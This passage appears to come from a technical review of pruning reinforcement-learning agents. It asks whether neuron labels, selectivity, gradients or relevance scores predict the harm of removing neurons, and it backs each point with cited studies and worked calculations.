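Pruning a finished agent differs from gradual pruning, in which the surviving weights keep training after every cut and have the last 20% of the run to adjust once the cuts stop. In four games that Obando-Ceron and colleagues examined closely, gradual pruning also made the value estimates less variable, kept the weights smaller and reduced the number of dormant neurons. A finished agent can't benefit from any of this, and its remaining weights developed alongside the removed ones.

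The percentages also depend heavily on the network's size before pruning. Graesser and colleagues reported in 2022 that the performance of PPO agents of normal width almost completely collapsed at 99% sparsity. Obando-Ceron and colleagues made the networks five times wider and found strong performance at 99%. But that widening gives 25 times as many weights between hidden layers, so the remaining 1% is still a quarter of the number in an unpruned network of normal width.

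Ma and colleagues found that, in a large enough network, it hardly seems to matter which weights are removed. They removed weights at random before training, so the choice could not depend on what any weight had learned. On difficult simulated robot tasks, networks of about 109 million weights did better as the share of weights removed (the sparsity) rose to 90%, with returns up to 40% higher than those of unpruned networks of the same size. Networks of the default size, about 4.5 million weights, got much worse at high sparsity. At 90% sparsity, the large networks still had about 11 million weights, more than twice as many as the default network had before pruning.

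Harder tasks can reduce how much pruning an agent tolerates. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) reports magnitude pruning on five tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of tests for simulated humanoid robots. Pruning half the weights brought limited gains, while pruning 95% made training collapse early. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that in agents that learn several tasks at once, networks at 80% and 95% sparsity often matched or beat an unpruned one. At 99%, one of the three network designs deteriorated late in training as its neurons' representations became less varied.

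All of these figures count weights, so they don't measure how many neurons an agent could do without. A network can lose most of its weights while keeping nearly all its neurons. If each neuron has 64 incoming weights and an engineer removes 95% of them at random, the chance that a given neuron loses all 64 is about $0.95^{64}$, or 4%. In a layer of 64 neurons, only two or three would lose all their inputs.

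### Pruning a finished agent

Lu, Alemi and Rawassizadeh (2024) come closest to testing that in *The Impact of Quantization and Pruning on Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*. They trained agents with five methods, including PPO and SAC, on five MuJoCo tasks. They then removed the neurons with the smallest weights, in cuts of 5% to 70%, to find the largest cut that preserved at least 90% of the original return. They apparently did not retrain the agents after pruning.

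These agents tolerated much less pruning than the results from pruning during training might suggest. In 11 of the 25 combinations of method and task, the best cut was 5%, the smallest tested. Only five combinations allowed a cut of more than half. Even these figures overstate how much can be removed without hurting performance, because in ten of the 25 cases the pruned agent's listed return is below 90% of the original. For example, the return of a PPO agent controlling Ant, a four-legged robot, fell from 1,564 to 263 after a 5% cut.

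Some of the agents that withstood heavy pruning had not learned much before it. On the Ant task, an agent trained with TRPO, an older method, lost 70% of its neurons and its return rose from 769 to 979. The SAC agent on the same task had a return of about 3,500 before pruning. When an agent performs poorly to begin with, pruning can't lower its return much, so a stable return is little evidence that the engineer picked the right neurons.

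*Neural Network Compression for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Ivanov, Larionov and colleagues, 2024) reports making agents' networks up to 400 times smaller without loss of quality. Pruning 99% of the weights made the networks 100 times smaller, and storing each remaining weight in 8 bits instead of 32 made them another 4 times smaller. This worked on two MuJoCo tasks, Hopper and Swimmer, but on HalfCheetah the limit was 80% of the weights. With SAC on Hopper, Ivanov and colleagues removed 99% of the weights, whereas Lu and colleagues could remove only 20% of the neurons. On HalfCheetah, Lu and colleagues could remove only 5%. Ivanov and colleagues also pruned gradually during training, on the same schedule as Obando-Ceron and colleagues, rather than pruning finished agents. Because the two experiments differ in both what they removed and when, it is unclear how much each difference contributes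 to the gap.

An engineer can also start from a finished agent and retrain. Livne and Cohen (2020), in *PoPS*, use the finished agent as a teacher. They record its value estimates $q^T_i$ in many states, prune a student network gradually, and train the student to reproduce the teacher's preferences among actions by minimising

$$\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q^T_i}{\tau}\right) \cdot \log\frac{\mathrm{softmax}(q^T_i/\tau)}{\mathrm{softmax}(q^S_i)}.$$

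Here $q^S_i$ are the student's estimates, softmax turns a list of estimates into probabilities, and a small temperature $\tau$ (unrelated to the dormancy threshold) shifts the teacher's probabilities toward its best action. Because the student copies the teacher, it doesn't have to rediscover good actions by trial and error after each cut. If the student's performance drops too far, pruning pauses until performance recovers. The method then builds a new, smaller network, with each layer sized by how much of it survived, trains that network, and repeats the process until pruning removes nothing more.

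The final networks performed strongly on four tasks at less than 1% of the original size. Two other pruning methods could not shrink the network below 28% of its original size on Cartpole, 68% on Lunar Lander, 6% on Pong and 8% on Pacman without significantly harming performance. A tiny network can therefore represent a good policy for these tasks, but 99% of the teacher's neurons weren't necessarily useless, because the final network is a new one that learned to imitate the teacher.

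Retraining after pruning is still used for much larger models. *SPAR* (2026) prunes robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions, then applies supervised fine-tuning. The policies may still succeed less often than before pruning, so *SPAR* adds a round of PPO training in simulation, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

### Which inputs survive

Lu and colleagues also conclude that the lottery ticket hypothesis fails for agents. According to this hypothesis, a large network contains a small part that could have learned the task on its own from the same starting weights. Testing it requires retraining that part, which they don't seem to have done.

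Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler ran this test in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent, removed the 20% of the remaining weights closest to zero, reset the others to their starting values and trained again. After ten rounds, about 11% of the weights remain. They then tested what mattered about the surviving network by shuffling its starting weights, shuffling which connections survived, or choosing the connections entirely at random.

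In fully connected networks, the choice of which connections to keep mattered most. Shuffling the starting weights made little difference, but agents with shuffled or random connections failed at much lower sparsity. Pruning by magnitude therefore clearly worked better than pruning at random, unlike in the very large networks that Ma and colleagues studied. Starting weights mattered more in networks that process images. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also tolerated less pruning than networks that learned to copy an expert, possibly because exploring a task requires connections that the finished policy no longer uses.

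Obando-Ceron and colleagues had less success with a similar test. When they took the connections left by gradual pruning and retrained them from their original starting weights, the agent did worse than an unpruned one.

In the first layer, pruning cut off whole inputs. In a grid game where the agent collects coins while avoiding poison and two patrolling enemies, pruning disconnected the inputs for squares that the enemies could never reach. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, it kept information about enemy bullets only when they were one step from hitting the agent. In Freeway, where the agent crosses a road, it removed more information about the slowest car than about any other. For the grid game, Vischer and colleagues trained a new, unpruned network on only the remaining inputs, and it learned as quickly as a network that received every input.

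Weight magnitude was enough to find these cuts, which are the ones a person reading labels might have hoped to make. For the unreachable squares, this is probably because an input that is always zero produces no gradient for its weights, so they stay at their small starting values while useful weights grow. Pruning them could be dangerous if conditions change, because the agent would be unable to detect an enemy that later entered one of those squares.

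### Why harmless removal proves little

How much of a network can be removed varies between agents. *PoPS* and gradual pruning show that trained policies often need only a small fraction of their weights. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions an extreme case from 2019, in which evolved networks of 6 to 18 neurons played Atari games competitively. But an agent that has learned to use a larger network may depend on most of it, as many of Lu and colleagues' agents seem to.

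Where there is a lot of slack, almost any criterion will look good. Suppose that only four of the 64 neurons in a layer matter. Someone who removes ten neurons at random will miss all four about half the time:

$$\binom{54}{4}\bigg/\binom{64}{4} \approx 0.50.$$

An engineer who removes ten neurons chosen by their labels and sees no harm therefore learns very little about the labels. Removing 30 without harm would be stronger evidence, because a random choice of 30 would miss all four only 7% of the time.

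Agents with few neurons to spare are better for comparing pruning criteria. Lu and colleagues tried only weight magnitude, so their results don't show whether the agents that failed after a 5% cut had no neurons to spare or lost the wrong ones. If they lost the wrong ones, a criterion that considers what each neuron does could work better.

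## Does knowing what a neuron responds to predict the harm of removing it?

Labels can improve on weight size as a pruning criterion only if what a neuron responds to indicates what it does for the agent. Three quantities are easy to confuse. Fit is how closely the label matches the states in which the neuron is active. Push is how far the neuron moves the network's output, and towards which action. Loss is how much removing the neuron reduces the agent's return.

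A neuron's label comes from its activations, which depend on its incoming weights, while its push also depends on its outgoing weights. If an engineer set the outgoing weights to zero, the neuron's label and Jaccard similarity on the same recorded states would not change, but the neuron would no longer affect anything. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that a neuron matters. Neurons with good labels may still tend to matter in trained networks, but only experiments can show whether they do.

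### Fit and push in the Blackjack agent

The original version of Jiang and colleagues' paper gives enough numbers to calculate the push of three neurons in the Blackjack agent. A neuron with activation $h_j$ moves the gap between the agent's value estimates for "hit" and "stick" by

$$p_j = (w_{\text{hit}} - w_{\text{stick}})\,h_j,$$

where a positive number favours hitting. Neuron 13, whose label is a total of 6 to 10, has a weight of −0.352 for hit and −0.811 for stick. Its activation is 2.042 when the player holds 6, so its push is 0.459 × 2.042, or 0.94. Neuron 17, whose label is a dealer's card of 7 to 10, has weights of −0.083 and −0.195 and an activation of 1.069 when the player holds 15. Its push is only 0.12. Neuron 17 has the better label, but neuron 13 has about eight times the push.

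Whether removing a neuron changes the action depends on the total gap between the two estimates. The paper does not give this gap, but we can estimate it roughly from the rules of the game. The last column below shows the gap for a perfect player, assuming an infinite deck, a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1.

| Neuron | Jaccard similarity | Example hand | Push | Gap for a perfect player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
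| 28 | 0.92 | 20 against a dealer's 9 | 0.44 towards stick | 1.61 towards stick |
| 17 | 0.89 | 15 against a dealer's 9 | 0.12 towards hit | 0.07 towards hit |
| 13 | 0.79 | 6 against a dealer's 9 | 0.94 towards hit | 0.25 towards hit |

If the agent's estimates are close to these, removing neuron 13 would make it stick on 6, which is a serious mistake. Removing neuron 17 would make it stick on 15, which is a very minor mistake. Removing neuron 28, which has the best label of the three, would not change the action in its example hand.

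The agent's real estimates may well differ from a perfect player's. The calculation also assumes that these neurons feed the two outputs directly. The published weights imply this, although the paper describes three layers of 64 hidden units and places these neurons in the second layer.

Other neurons or the bias can also cancel much of a neuron's effect. Neuron 13 lowers the estimate for hitting by 0.72 and the estimate for sticking by 1.66. No hand can end worse than −1, so if the final estimate is realistic, other neurons or the bias must offset much of that reduction.

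A neuron's activity can be just as poor a guide to its effect on the network's output. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* describes a network that predicts a chaotic time series. The hidden neuron with the largest outgoing weight contributed a lot to the output even though its activity barely fluctuated, while the neuron with the smallest weight fluctuated widely and contributed little.

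### From a changed action to a lower return

Even when removing a neuron changes an action, the agent may lose little by it. Let $\pi$ be the intact agent and $\pi'$ the agent after the removal. A standard identity in reinforcement learning gives the loss:

$$\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(V^{\pi}(s_t) - Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\Big)\right]$$

The states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ are those of the damaged agent. The term in the inner brackets is the return lost by taking one action if the intact agent took over immediately afterwards. The loss therefore depends on how often the damaged agent reaches states where it acts differently, and on how bad those actions are.

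A label can help with the first of these. Neuron 13's example hand, a player total of 6 against a dealer's 9, comes up about once in 730 hands, since the player holds 6 in 3 of 169 opening deals and the dealer shows a 9 in 1 of 13. But the neuron's label covers totals of 6 to 10, which make up about 15% of opening deals. Hitting is always right on those totals because no card can take the player over 21. An engineer who read the label would know to check all of those hands before removing the neuron.

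*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) studies an agent that plays Go on a 7×7 board. Pravetz sorted the agent's internal states into 64 clusters, called concepts, and trained a policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. The paper measures how often each concept comes up and, separately, how much removing it harms the agent's play. To remove a concept, Pravetz made the agent play random legal moves whenever that concept came up. The intact agent won all its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program. Each result below comes from 500 games.

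| Concept | Share of positions | Win rate after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

Ablating concept C16 lowered the win rate by 48.2 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for C47, even though C47 was active twice as often. Ablating C29 lowered it as much as ablating C47 did, though C29 was active less than a fifth as often. Ranking concepts by activity would therefore have protected C47 over C16, whose removal did more harm. Pravetz also reports that removing three concepts raised the win rate, which is hard to reconcile with an intact agent that never lost.

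These concepts are learned clusters, each defined by a pattern across 128 numbers, so the experiment did not remove any neurons. Playing at random is also harsher than silencing a neuron, because the rest of the network cannot produce a sensible move. The results show how much good decisions matter in each kind of position, at least against GnuGo, which is weak on such a small board. A policy that made the same choice in every position beat it in 97.2% of games. Nobody had described the concepts in words, so the experiment could not test whether a description of C16 would have revealed its importance.

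### Selective neurons in image classifiers

Researchers first tested the link between what a neuron responds to and how much it matters on image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used class selectivity, which compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all the others, $\mu_{-\max}$:

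$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit that responds only to cats scores 1 for selectivity, and one that responds equally to everything scores 0. The researchers then ablated units and recorded the change in accuracy. Selectivity did not predict importance well. In early layers the more selective units tended to matter less, and in later layers there was no relationship. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) discusses these results and adds that ablating most single neurons hardly affected accuracy.

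*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a reply from later that year, confirms that removing one unit does little harm on average, but finds that it often does serious harm to a few classes. For example, removing a unit that responded to beds greatly damaged recognition of bed-related classes. Average accuracy can hide such damage. If one of 100 equally common classes falls from 80% accuracy to 30%, the average falls by only half a percentage point.

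By this account, a unit's description predicts which inputs will suffer from its removal, but not how much average performance will fall. Such selective damage may matter more for agents, because a classifier that has lost its bed unit still handles pictures of dogs normally, while a lander that can no longer touch down will fail on every run.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether networks need selective units by adding a term to the training loss that discouraged selectivity. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they conclude from the results that networks do not need to learn selectivity, that learning it sometimes impairs them, and that studying it in single neurons may be a "red herring".

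This is limited evidence about pruning, because a network that could have learned the task without selective units may still rely on the ones it has. Leavitt and Morcos also review an experiment in which removing units one at a time again showed no benefit from selectivity, but removing many cumulatively suggested that selective units were mildly useful. They suggest that redundancy explains the difference, since a network can compensate for one missing unit more easily than for many.

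Class selectivity is also narrower than a concept label. A neuron that tracks how fast a lander is falling may have an accurate label without favouring any one action. These studies give reason to doubt that clearly tuned neurons are the important ones, but they do not test labels like those of Jiang and colleagues.

### Silencing parts of an agent

Most ablation studies of agents remove groups of neurons. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained an agent on three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, and keeping such a pole balanced. Its policy network had 400 units in the first hidden layer and 300 in the second. They set a block of neighbouring units to zero, ran the agent, then moved the block along by ten units and repeated the test. The blocks covered 5% to 90% of a layer.

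The effects depended heavily on the task and the layer:

- On the balancing task, removing up to half of the first layer generally did no harm, but small cuts to the second layer reduced the return sharply.
- On the pendulum task, removing up to a third of the second layer made only a marginal difference.
- On the cart-pole swing-up, most cuts of 30% reduced the return in the first layer, and all of them did in the second.

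Some removals raised the return. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the removed units had been competing with others, but with so many blocks tested, a few removals might have raised the return by chance.

They also argue that the first layer handles swinging up and the second handles controlling the cart, because pruning the first layer hurt most in the swing-up tasks and pruning the second hurt most in the cart tasks. But the agent learned each task separately, so this compares three different networks. The same pattern could arise if the tasks left different layers with spare capacity.

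In the cart-pole swing-up task, removing most blocks of 20 first-layer units hardly changed the return, but removing units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 made the agent fail. In the intact agent, most units' activations correlated only weakly with the agent's action, yet the layer as a whole switched between two distinct patterns as the cart changed direction. Someone looking for units that obviously steer left or right would have found few, although the units steered the cart together.

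In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) measured how removing neurons changes the actions of a robot that guides a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. They trained the robot's controller five times from scratch, divided its second-to-last layer into ten groups of neurons, and removed one group at a time while showing the controller 24 images of wires. Removing most groups changed the action little, and no removal made the controller unable to produce a particular movement. They clustered the groups by their effects and found six types, each of which appeared in at least four of the five trainings.

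Each group shifted the output in the same direction regardless of the image, and Lillian and colleagues take this as a sign that different groups have different functions. But the consistent direction is partly a result of arithmetic. These neurons' activations are never negative, so a neuron that feeds an output directly through a positive weight can only raise that output. The study recorded actions but not task success, so it is unclear whether any of the shifts would have made the loop touch the wire.

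Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, came closer to testing whether a neuron's responses predict the harm of removing it. They trained a simulated rodent on four tasks, one of which required it to touch a ball and touch it again 800 milliseconds later. Two versions of the agent each developed a habitual movement for reaching the ball, such as a spinning jump. The researchers ranked neurons by how much their activity changed during the movement, then fixed the highest-ranked neurons at their average activity.

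Fixing the activity of 64 neurons, half of the final policy layer, disrupted the spinning jump. Fixing jump-related neurons in the core, an earlier part of the network, had a much milder effect. The rodent still jumped but sometimes missed the ball. Neurons in both places responded to the jump, so an engineer could not have identified which ones produced it from their responses alone. Merel and colleagues do not describe a comparison with 64 randomly chosen neurons, and fixing any half of the final layer might have disrupted the jump.

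The best evidence that a neuron's responses can predict the harm of removing it comes from a model of decision-making in the brain. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) used PPO to train 20 recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another. Each network had 256 neurons and learned five tasks that involved choosing the more valuable offer. In the sequential task, the network had to remember one offer until it saw the other, and in the ternary task it chose among three. The researchers grouped neurons by how much their activity varied in each task and found a group for the sequential task, another for the ternary task and one that all five tasks shared.

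Silencing the sequential group specifically impaired the sequential task, and silencing the ternary group impaired the ternary task. Silencing the shared group badly damaged all five tasks. Some of this selectivity was probably inevitable, because removing a neuron that is inactive throughout a task can't affect that task. The more informative result is that each special group was necessary for its own task, since its neurons could have been active without being useful.

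Finer descriptions of neurons within a task predicted the harm less reliably. Silencing the excitatory neurons that tracked the value of the chosen offer reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing those that tracked the final choice, even though the choice neurons might seem the most important for choosing correctly. Neuron 54 in the Pong agent was a similar case.

### Redundancy, compensation and neurons with several roles

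Suppose an agent scores 100 as long as neuron A or neuron B works, and 0 if neither does. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 100, so both look useless in single ablations, but removing both drops it to 0. Even if the two neurons had identical, accurate labels, we couldn't tell from those labels whether the network needs one of them or both.

One way to credit such neurons fairly is the Shapley value, which averages a neuron's contribution over many different combinations. Put the neurons in a random order and let $S$ be the ones that come before neuron $i$. If $R(S)$ is the agent's score when only the neurons in $S$ work, then

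$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_S\big[R(S \cup \{i\}) - R(S)\big].$$

In the example, whichever neuron comes first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 50.

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared this method with single ablations in a tiny network that plays Space Invaders. The network, produced by an evolutionary algorithm, scored 337 on average, while random play scored 148. Removing neuron 0, the output for "do nothing", had little effect. But cutting only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single removal, even though removing the whole neuron also removes that connection.

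Two connections to neuron 0 normally balance each other. One input raises its activation, and its connection to itself lowers it. If only the self-connection is cut, the agent chooses "do nothing" too often and freezes. Cutting the input as well restores normal play. Removing the whole neuron does no harm because it removes both connections.

Neuron 0 ranked as the most important neuron in the network by Shapley value, and Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single ablations give biased results. Their conclusion is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the network works. But an engineer deciding whether to delete only neuron 0 needs just the single ablation, which correctly showed that the agent could do without it. An engineer who relied on Shapley values alone would have kept it. Adding up the results of single ablations is risky, however, because ten neurons that are each harmless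 to remove may be essential as a group.

An agent can also compensate for a removed neuron without retraining. If a lander drifts to the right after the removal, the drift appears in its next state, and the remaining neurons may correct it. Removing a neuron that strongly affects the agent's actions might then reduce performance only slightly. But the same feedback can also let small errors build up.

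When a neuron has several roles, its label may describe only the most common one. If the other roles are rare, they will barely affect the Jaccard score, just as the score barely differed between "either leg" and "both legs" in the lander. Neurons with several roles seem to be common. In Battista and colleagues' networks, a few neurons specialised in one quantity, such as the value of an offer, while mixed responses were widespread among the rest.

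### Why activity in ordinary data misses the effect of an edit

Redundancy is part of a more general problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically and studies four language models with sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders represent a model's activations as combinations of features called latents, of which there are thousands but only a few are active at a time. Researchers usually look for the latents behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs, then ablate them and expect the behaviour to change.

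Knowing what a neuron responds to can fail to predict the harm of removing it, even in a very simple case. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the output depends only on the second. In recorded data the first neuron predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. Data from ordinary inputs can't show which neuron the output depends on, because their activations never differ.

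Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the effect a linear fit predicts and the actual effect of a small edit has exactly three sources:

- Other activations usually change along with the latent, whereas the edit changes only the latent.
- The output may not respond in a straight line, so a slope fitted across many inputs can differ from the slope at a typical input.
- Ablation makes the largest change where the latent is most active, and the output may be unusually sensitive there.

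The last source is especially relevant to rarely active neurons in agents. If $F$ is the gap between two action values, setting a neuron to zero changes $F$ on average by about

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[h_j\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\right] = -\mathbb{E}[h_j]\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\right] - \operatorname{Cov}\left(h_j, \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\right).$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 in 1% of states and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient is 1 in those same states and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The true average of their product is 0.1, a hundred times larger.

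The quantity on the left is gradient saliency with its sign kept. It correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the probability of the model's answer in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the linear fit. The fit did worse than chance partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It used activations only at the final position in the text, so it often predicted no change for latents that were active earlier.

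In an illustrative example chosen afterwards, a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an activity-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results.

Gradients also predict large changes less reliably. When the researchers pushed latents to five times their largest observed activation, the real effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. The study also used latents in a language model, so its results may not hold for neurons in an agent. Still, a concept label contains even less information than the study's scores, because the search for a label doesn't use the output.

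In at least one agent, gradients have agreed with ablation tests. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* describes a network that controls a walking robot, and uses the product of gradient and input to find the sensory neurons behind a hip movement that helps the robot recover from a disturbance. In separate ablation tests, the robot became significantly less robust. However, the gradient explained only a single movement at a particular moment, so the robot had to be run after ablation to find out whether it would still recover.

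## Has interpretation-guided pruning of agents worked?

The closest published tests prune agents by relevance scores rather than concept labels. They show that an engineer can rank an Atari agent's filters by relevance, delete the lowest-ranked ones, train what remains and get a working agent. They don't show that the agent works because of the ranking. Better-controlled experiments on image classifiers suggest that relevance can be a much better pruning criterion than weight size, mainly when the engineer can't retrain the network.

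### How relevance scores rank units

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from one output, such as a DQN agent's value estimate for "up", and works backwards. At each layer it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, proposed LRP as a pruning criterion. Their rule counts only contributions that raise the receiving neuron's value:

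$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(w_{ji}h_i)^+}{\sum_k (w_{jk}h_k)^+}\,R_j$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ji}$ is its weight into neuron $j$, and the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose neuron $j$ has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three neurons. Their shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The shares always add up to what neuron $j$ had, so the total stays the same from layer to layer:

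$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j$$

This property is called conservation. Because of it, Yeom and colleagues compare units across layers without rescaling the scores.

A filter has one activation for each position $p$ in its grid. To score a filter $f$, the engineer adds up its relevance over all positions and over a sample of inputs $X$:

$$S_f = \sum_{x \in X}\sum_{p} R_{f,p}(x)$$

The method prunes the filters with the lowest total relevance first. For an agent, the inputs are recorded states. Yeom and colleagues start every backward pass with a relevance of 1, so each input counts equally. If an engineer started from an agent's value estimates instead, states with a high expected return would dominate the total, and neurons that matter when the expected return is low could score too low.

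Adding up relevance over states also penalises neurons that are rarely active. A neuron with half the relevance in one state out of a thousand, and none in the others, averages 0.0005. It would rank below a neuron with a thousandth of the relevance in every state, which averages 0.001, even if the rarely active neuron prevents crashes.

Yeom and colleagues' rule also ignores inhibition. In the example above, the neuron that contributes −2 gets no relevance, yet removing it would double the input to neuron $j$ from 2 to 4. Neuron 13 in Jiang and colleagues' Blackjack agent would likewise score zero whichever action the agent chose, because both of its outgoing weights are negative (assuming that it feeds the outputs directly). But it lowers the value of "stick" much more than that of "hit", so removing it could make the agent stick on 6. Starting the backward pass from the gap between the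 two action values would fix this, because neuron 13 contributes positively to the gap when the agent hits.

Another version of LRP, the ε-rule, keeps the negative contributions. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs*, describe it as widely recognised as effective for pruning:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}h_i}{\sum_k w_{jk}h_k + \epsilon}\,R_j$$

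The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The three neurons in the example would now get 1.5, 0.5 and −1. If the network has no biases, its neurons replace negative values with zero, and $\epsilon$ is negligible, then the denominator cancels against the activation of neuron $j$ at every layer. Starting from an output $F$, the result is

$$R_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i},$$

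which is gradient saliency with its sign kept. In such a network, an engineer who prunes with the ε-rule is using an ordinary heuristic under another name.

Neither rule identifies what a unit encodes. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024) does this with an extra step. It first ranks the neurons in one layer of an agent by relevance and selects the smallest set that accounts for at least 90% of the total. To find which parts of the image a neuron in this set responds to, it then runs a second backward pass, which starts with a relevance of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the others and ends at the pixels. Comparing the resulting pixel relevances with a labelled picture shows how much of the neuron's relevance falls on, for example, the ball. An engineer could prune with this second score, but the paper uses it to study how agents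 learn.

Researchers had applied LRP to agents before anyone used it to prune them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) used it to explain an Atari agent's choice of actions. Black pixels have a value of zero, so the usual rule would give them no relevance, even when an empty part of the screen is informative. The paper therefore used a rule for the pixels that doesn't depend on their values. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same for its Atari agents. This rule isn't applied to hidden neurons, so a neuron with zero activation receives no relevance, even when its inactivity provides information to the rest of the network.

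### Atari agents pruned by relevance

The most direct test on agents is *LRP-based Policy Pruning and Distillation of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Embedded Systems* (2022). Xu and colleagues wanted policy networks small enough for devices with little memory. They ranked the convolutional filters of trained Atari agents by relevance, pruned the lowest-ranked ones and fine-tuned the network by training it to imitate the original agent (policy distillation, as in *PoPS*). The abstract reports reduced model size and inference time on several games but gives no pruning rates, rewards or comparisons with other pruning criteria.

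Deleting ten filters from a layer saves the same memory and computation whichever ten they are, so size and speed can't show whether the ranking was good. Only the agent's return depends on the choice, and here distillation makes the return hard to interpret. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) had already used imitation to train new, much smaller networks to play Atari games at expert level, so a pruned network can presumably relearn whatever it lost when the wrong filters were deleted.

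A fairer test of the ranking would measure the agent's return after pruning but before distillation, when the remaining filters haven't yet adapted. It would also prune copies of the same agent to the same extent, some by weight size and others at random. If these copies recovered as well after distillation as the LRP-pruned agent, LRP would have been unnecessary for producing the final agent, even if it had caused less damage at first.

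Luan and colleagues extended this work in 2023 to agents under attack. They compared standard agents with agents trained with RADIAL-RL, a method that makes an agent less sensitive to small changes in its observations. After pruning by relevance and distillation, the RADIAL-RL agents kept a higher reward than the standard agents across a range of attack strengths and pruning rates.

This is good evidence for robust training but almost no evidence about LRP, because both kinds of agent went through the same pruning. RADIAL-RL agents should do better under attack even before pruning. To show that relevance helps to preserve robustness, the experiment would have to hold the training fixed, vary the pruning criterion, and compare how much each criterion reduces return under attack. Comparing final returns isn't enough, because an agent that starts with a higher return can lose more and still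 finish ahead.

### When relevance beats weight size in classifiers

Yasui and colleagues made the comparisons that the Atari studies lack, using image classifiers. They pruned four classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories for tasks with only two of those categories, without retraining. They computed LRP relevance from 30 images per category and averaged accuracy over pruning levels from 0% to 95% of the filters. For VGG16, the average was 0.749 when they recalculated relevance after each cut and 0.719 when they calculated it once, compared with 0.429 for pruning by weight size. The gap was even larger for ResNet-50, where the two LRP versions scored 0.796 and 0.808 and weight size scored 0.362.

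The task explains part of this advantage. Relevance is calculated from pictures of the two categories that the engineer wants to keep, whereas the weights reflect all 1,000. An agent usually has to keep performing its whole task, so relevance would have a smaller advantage. It might help more when an agent trained on many tasks will only perform one.

Pruning can also distort the relevance rankings. If a cut damages the network's recognition of cats more than dogs, a weaker signal reaches the "cat" output. The filters that support "cat" then receive less relevance in the next round, so they are more likely to be pruned, which weakens cat recognition further. Yasui and colleagues saw this cascade end in models that predicted the same category for every input.

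They prevented it by measuring accuracy after every cut. With $A_c$ as the accuracy on category $c$ and $C$ categories in all, they used the harmonic mean,

$$A = \frac{C}{\sum_c 1/A_c},$$

which falls sharply when any one category does badly. If $A$ drops, the method halves the size of the cut. Once it is down to a single filter, it tries up to ten low-relevance filters one at a time and deletes the one that leaves $A$ highest. In effect, it uses relevance to draw up a shortlist and ablation to make the decision.

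This check raised LRP's score on VGG16 from 0.749 to 0.864. It raised the score for weight size from 0.429 to 0.812, which is higher than LRP's score without the check. When both criteria used the check, LRP's advantage was only 0.052. For an agent that takes little compute to simulate, testing each cut would therefore probably matter more than how the engineer ranks the neurons. The test should score different situations separately, such as a lander's descent and touchdown, because a single average could hide the start of a cascade.

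Weight size is also an easy criterion to beat when there is no retraining. Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, compared several criteria on a classifier that was 93.5% accurate before pruning. Their own criterion borrows from integrated gradients, an attribution method. It shrinks a neuron's weights $W$ towards zero in steps and adds up the size of the weights times the size of the gradient at each step:

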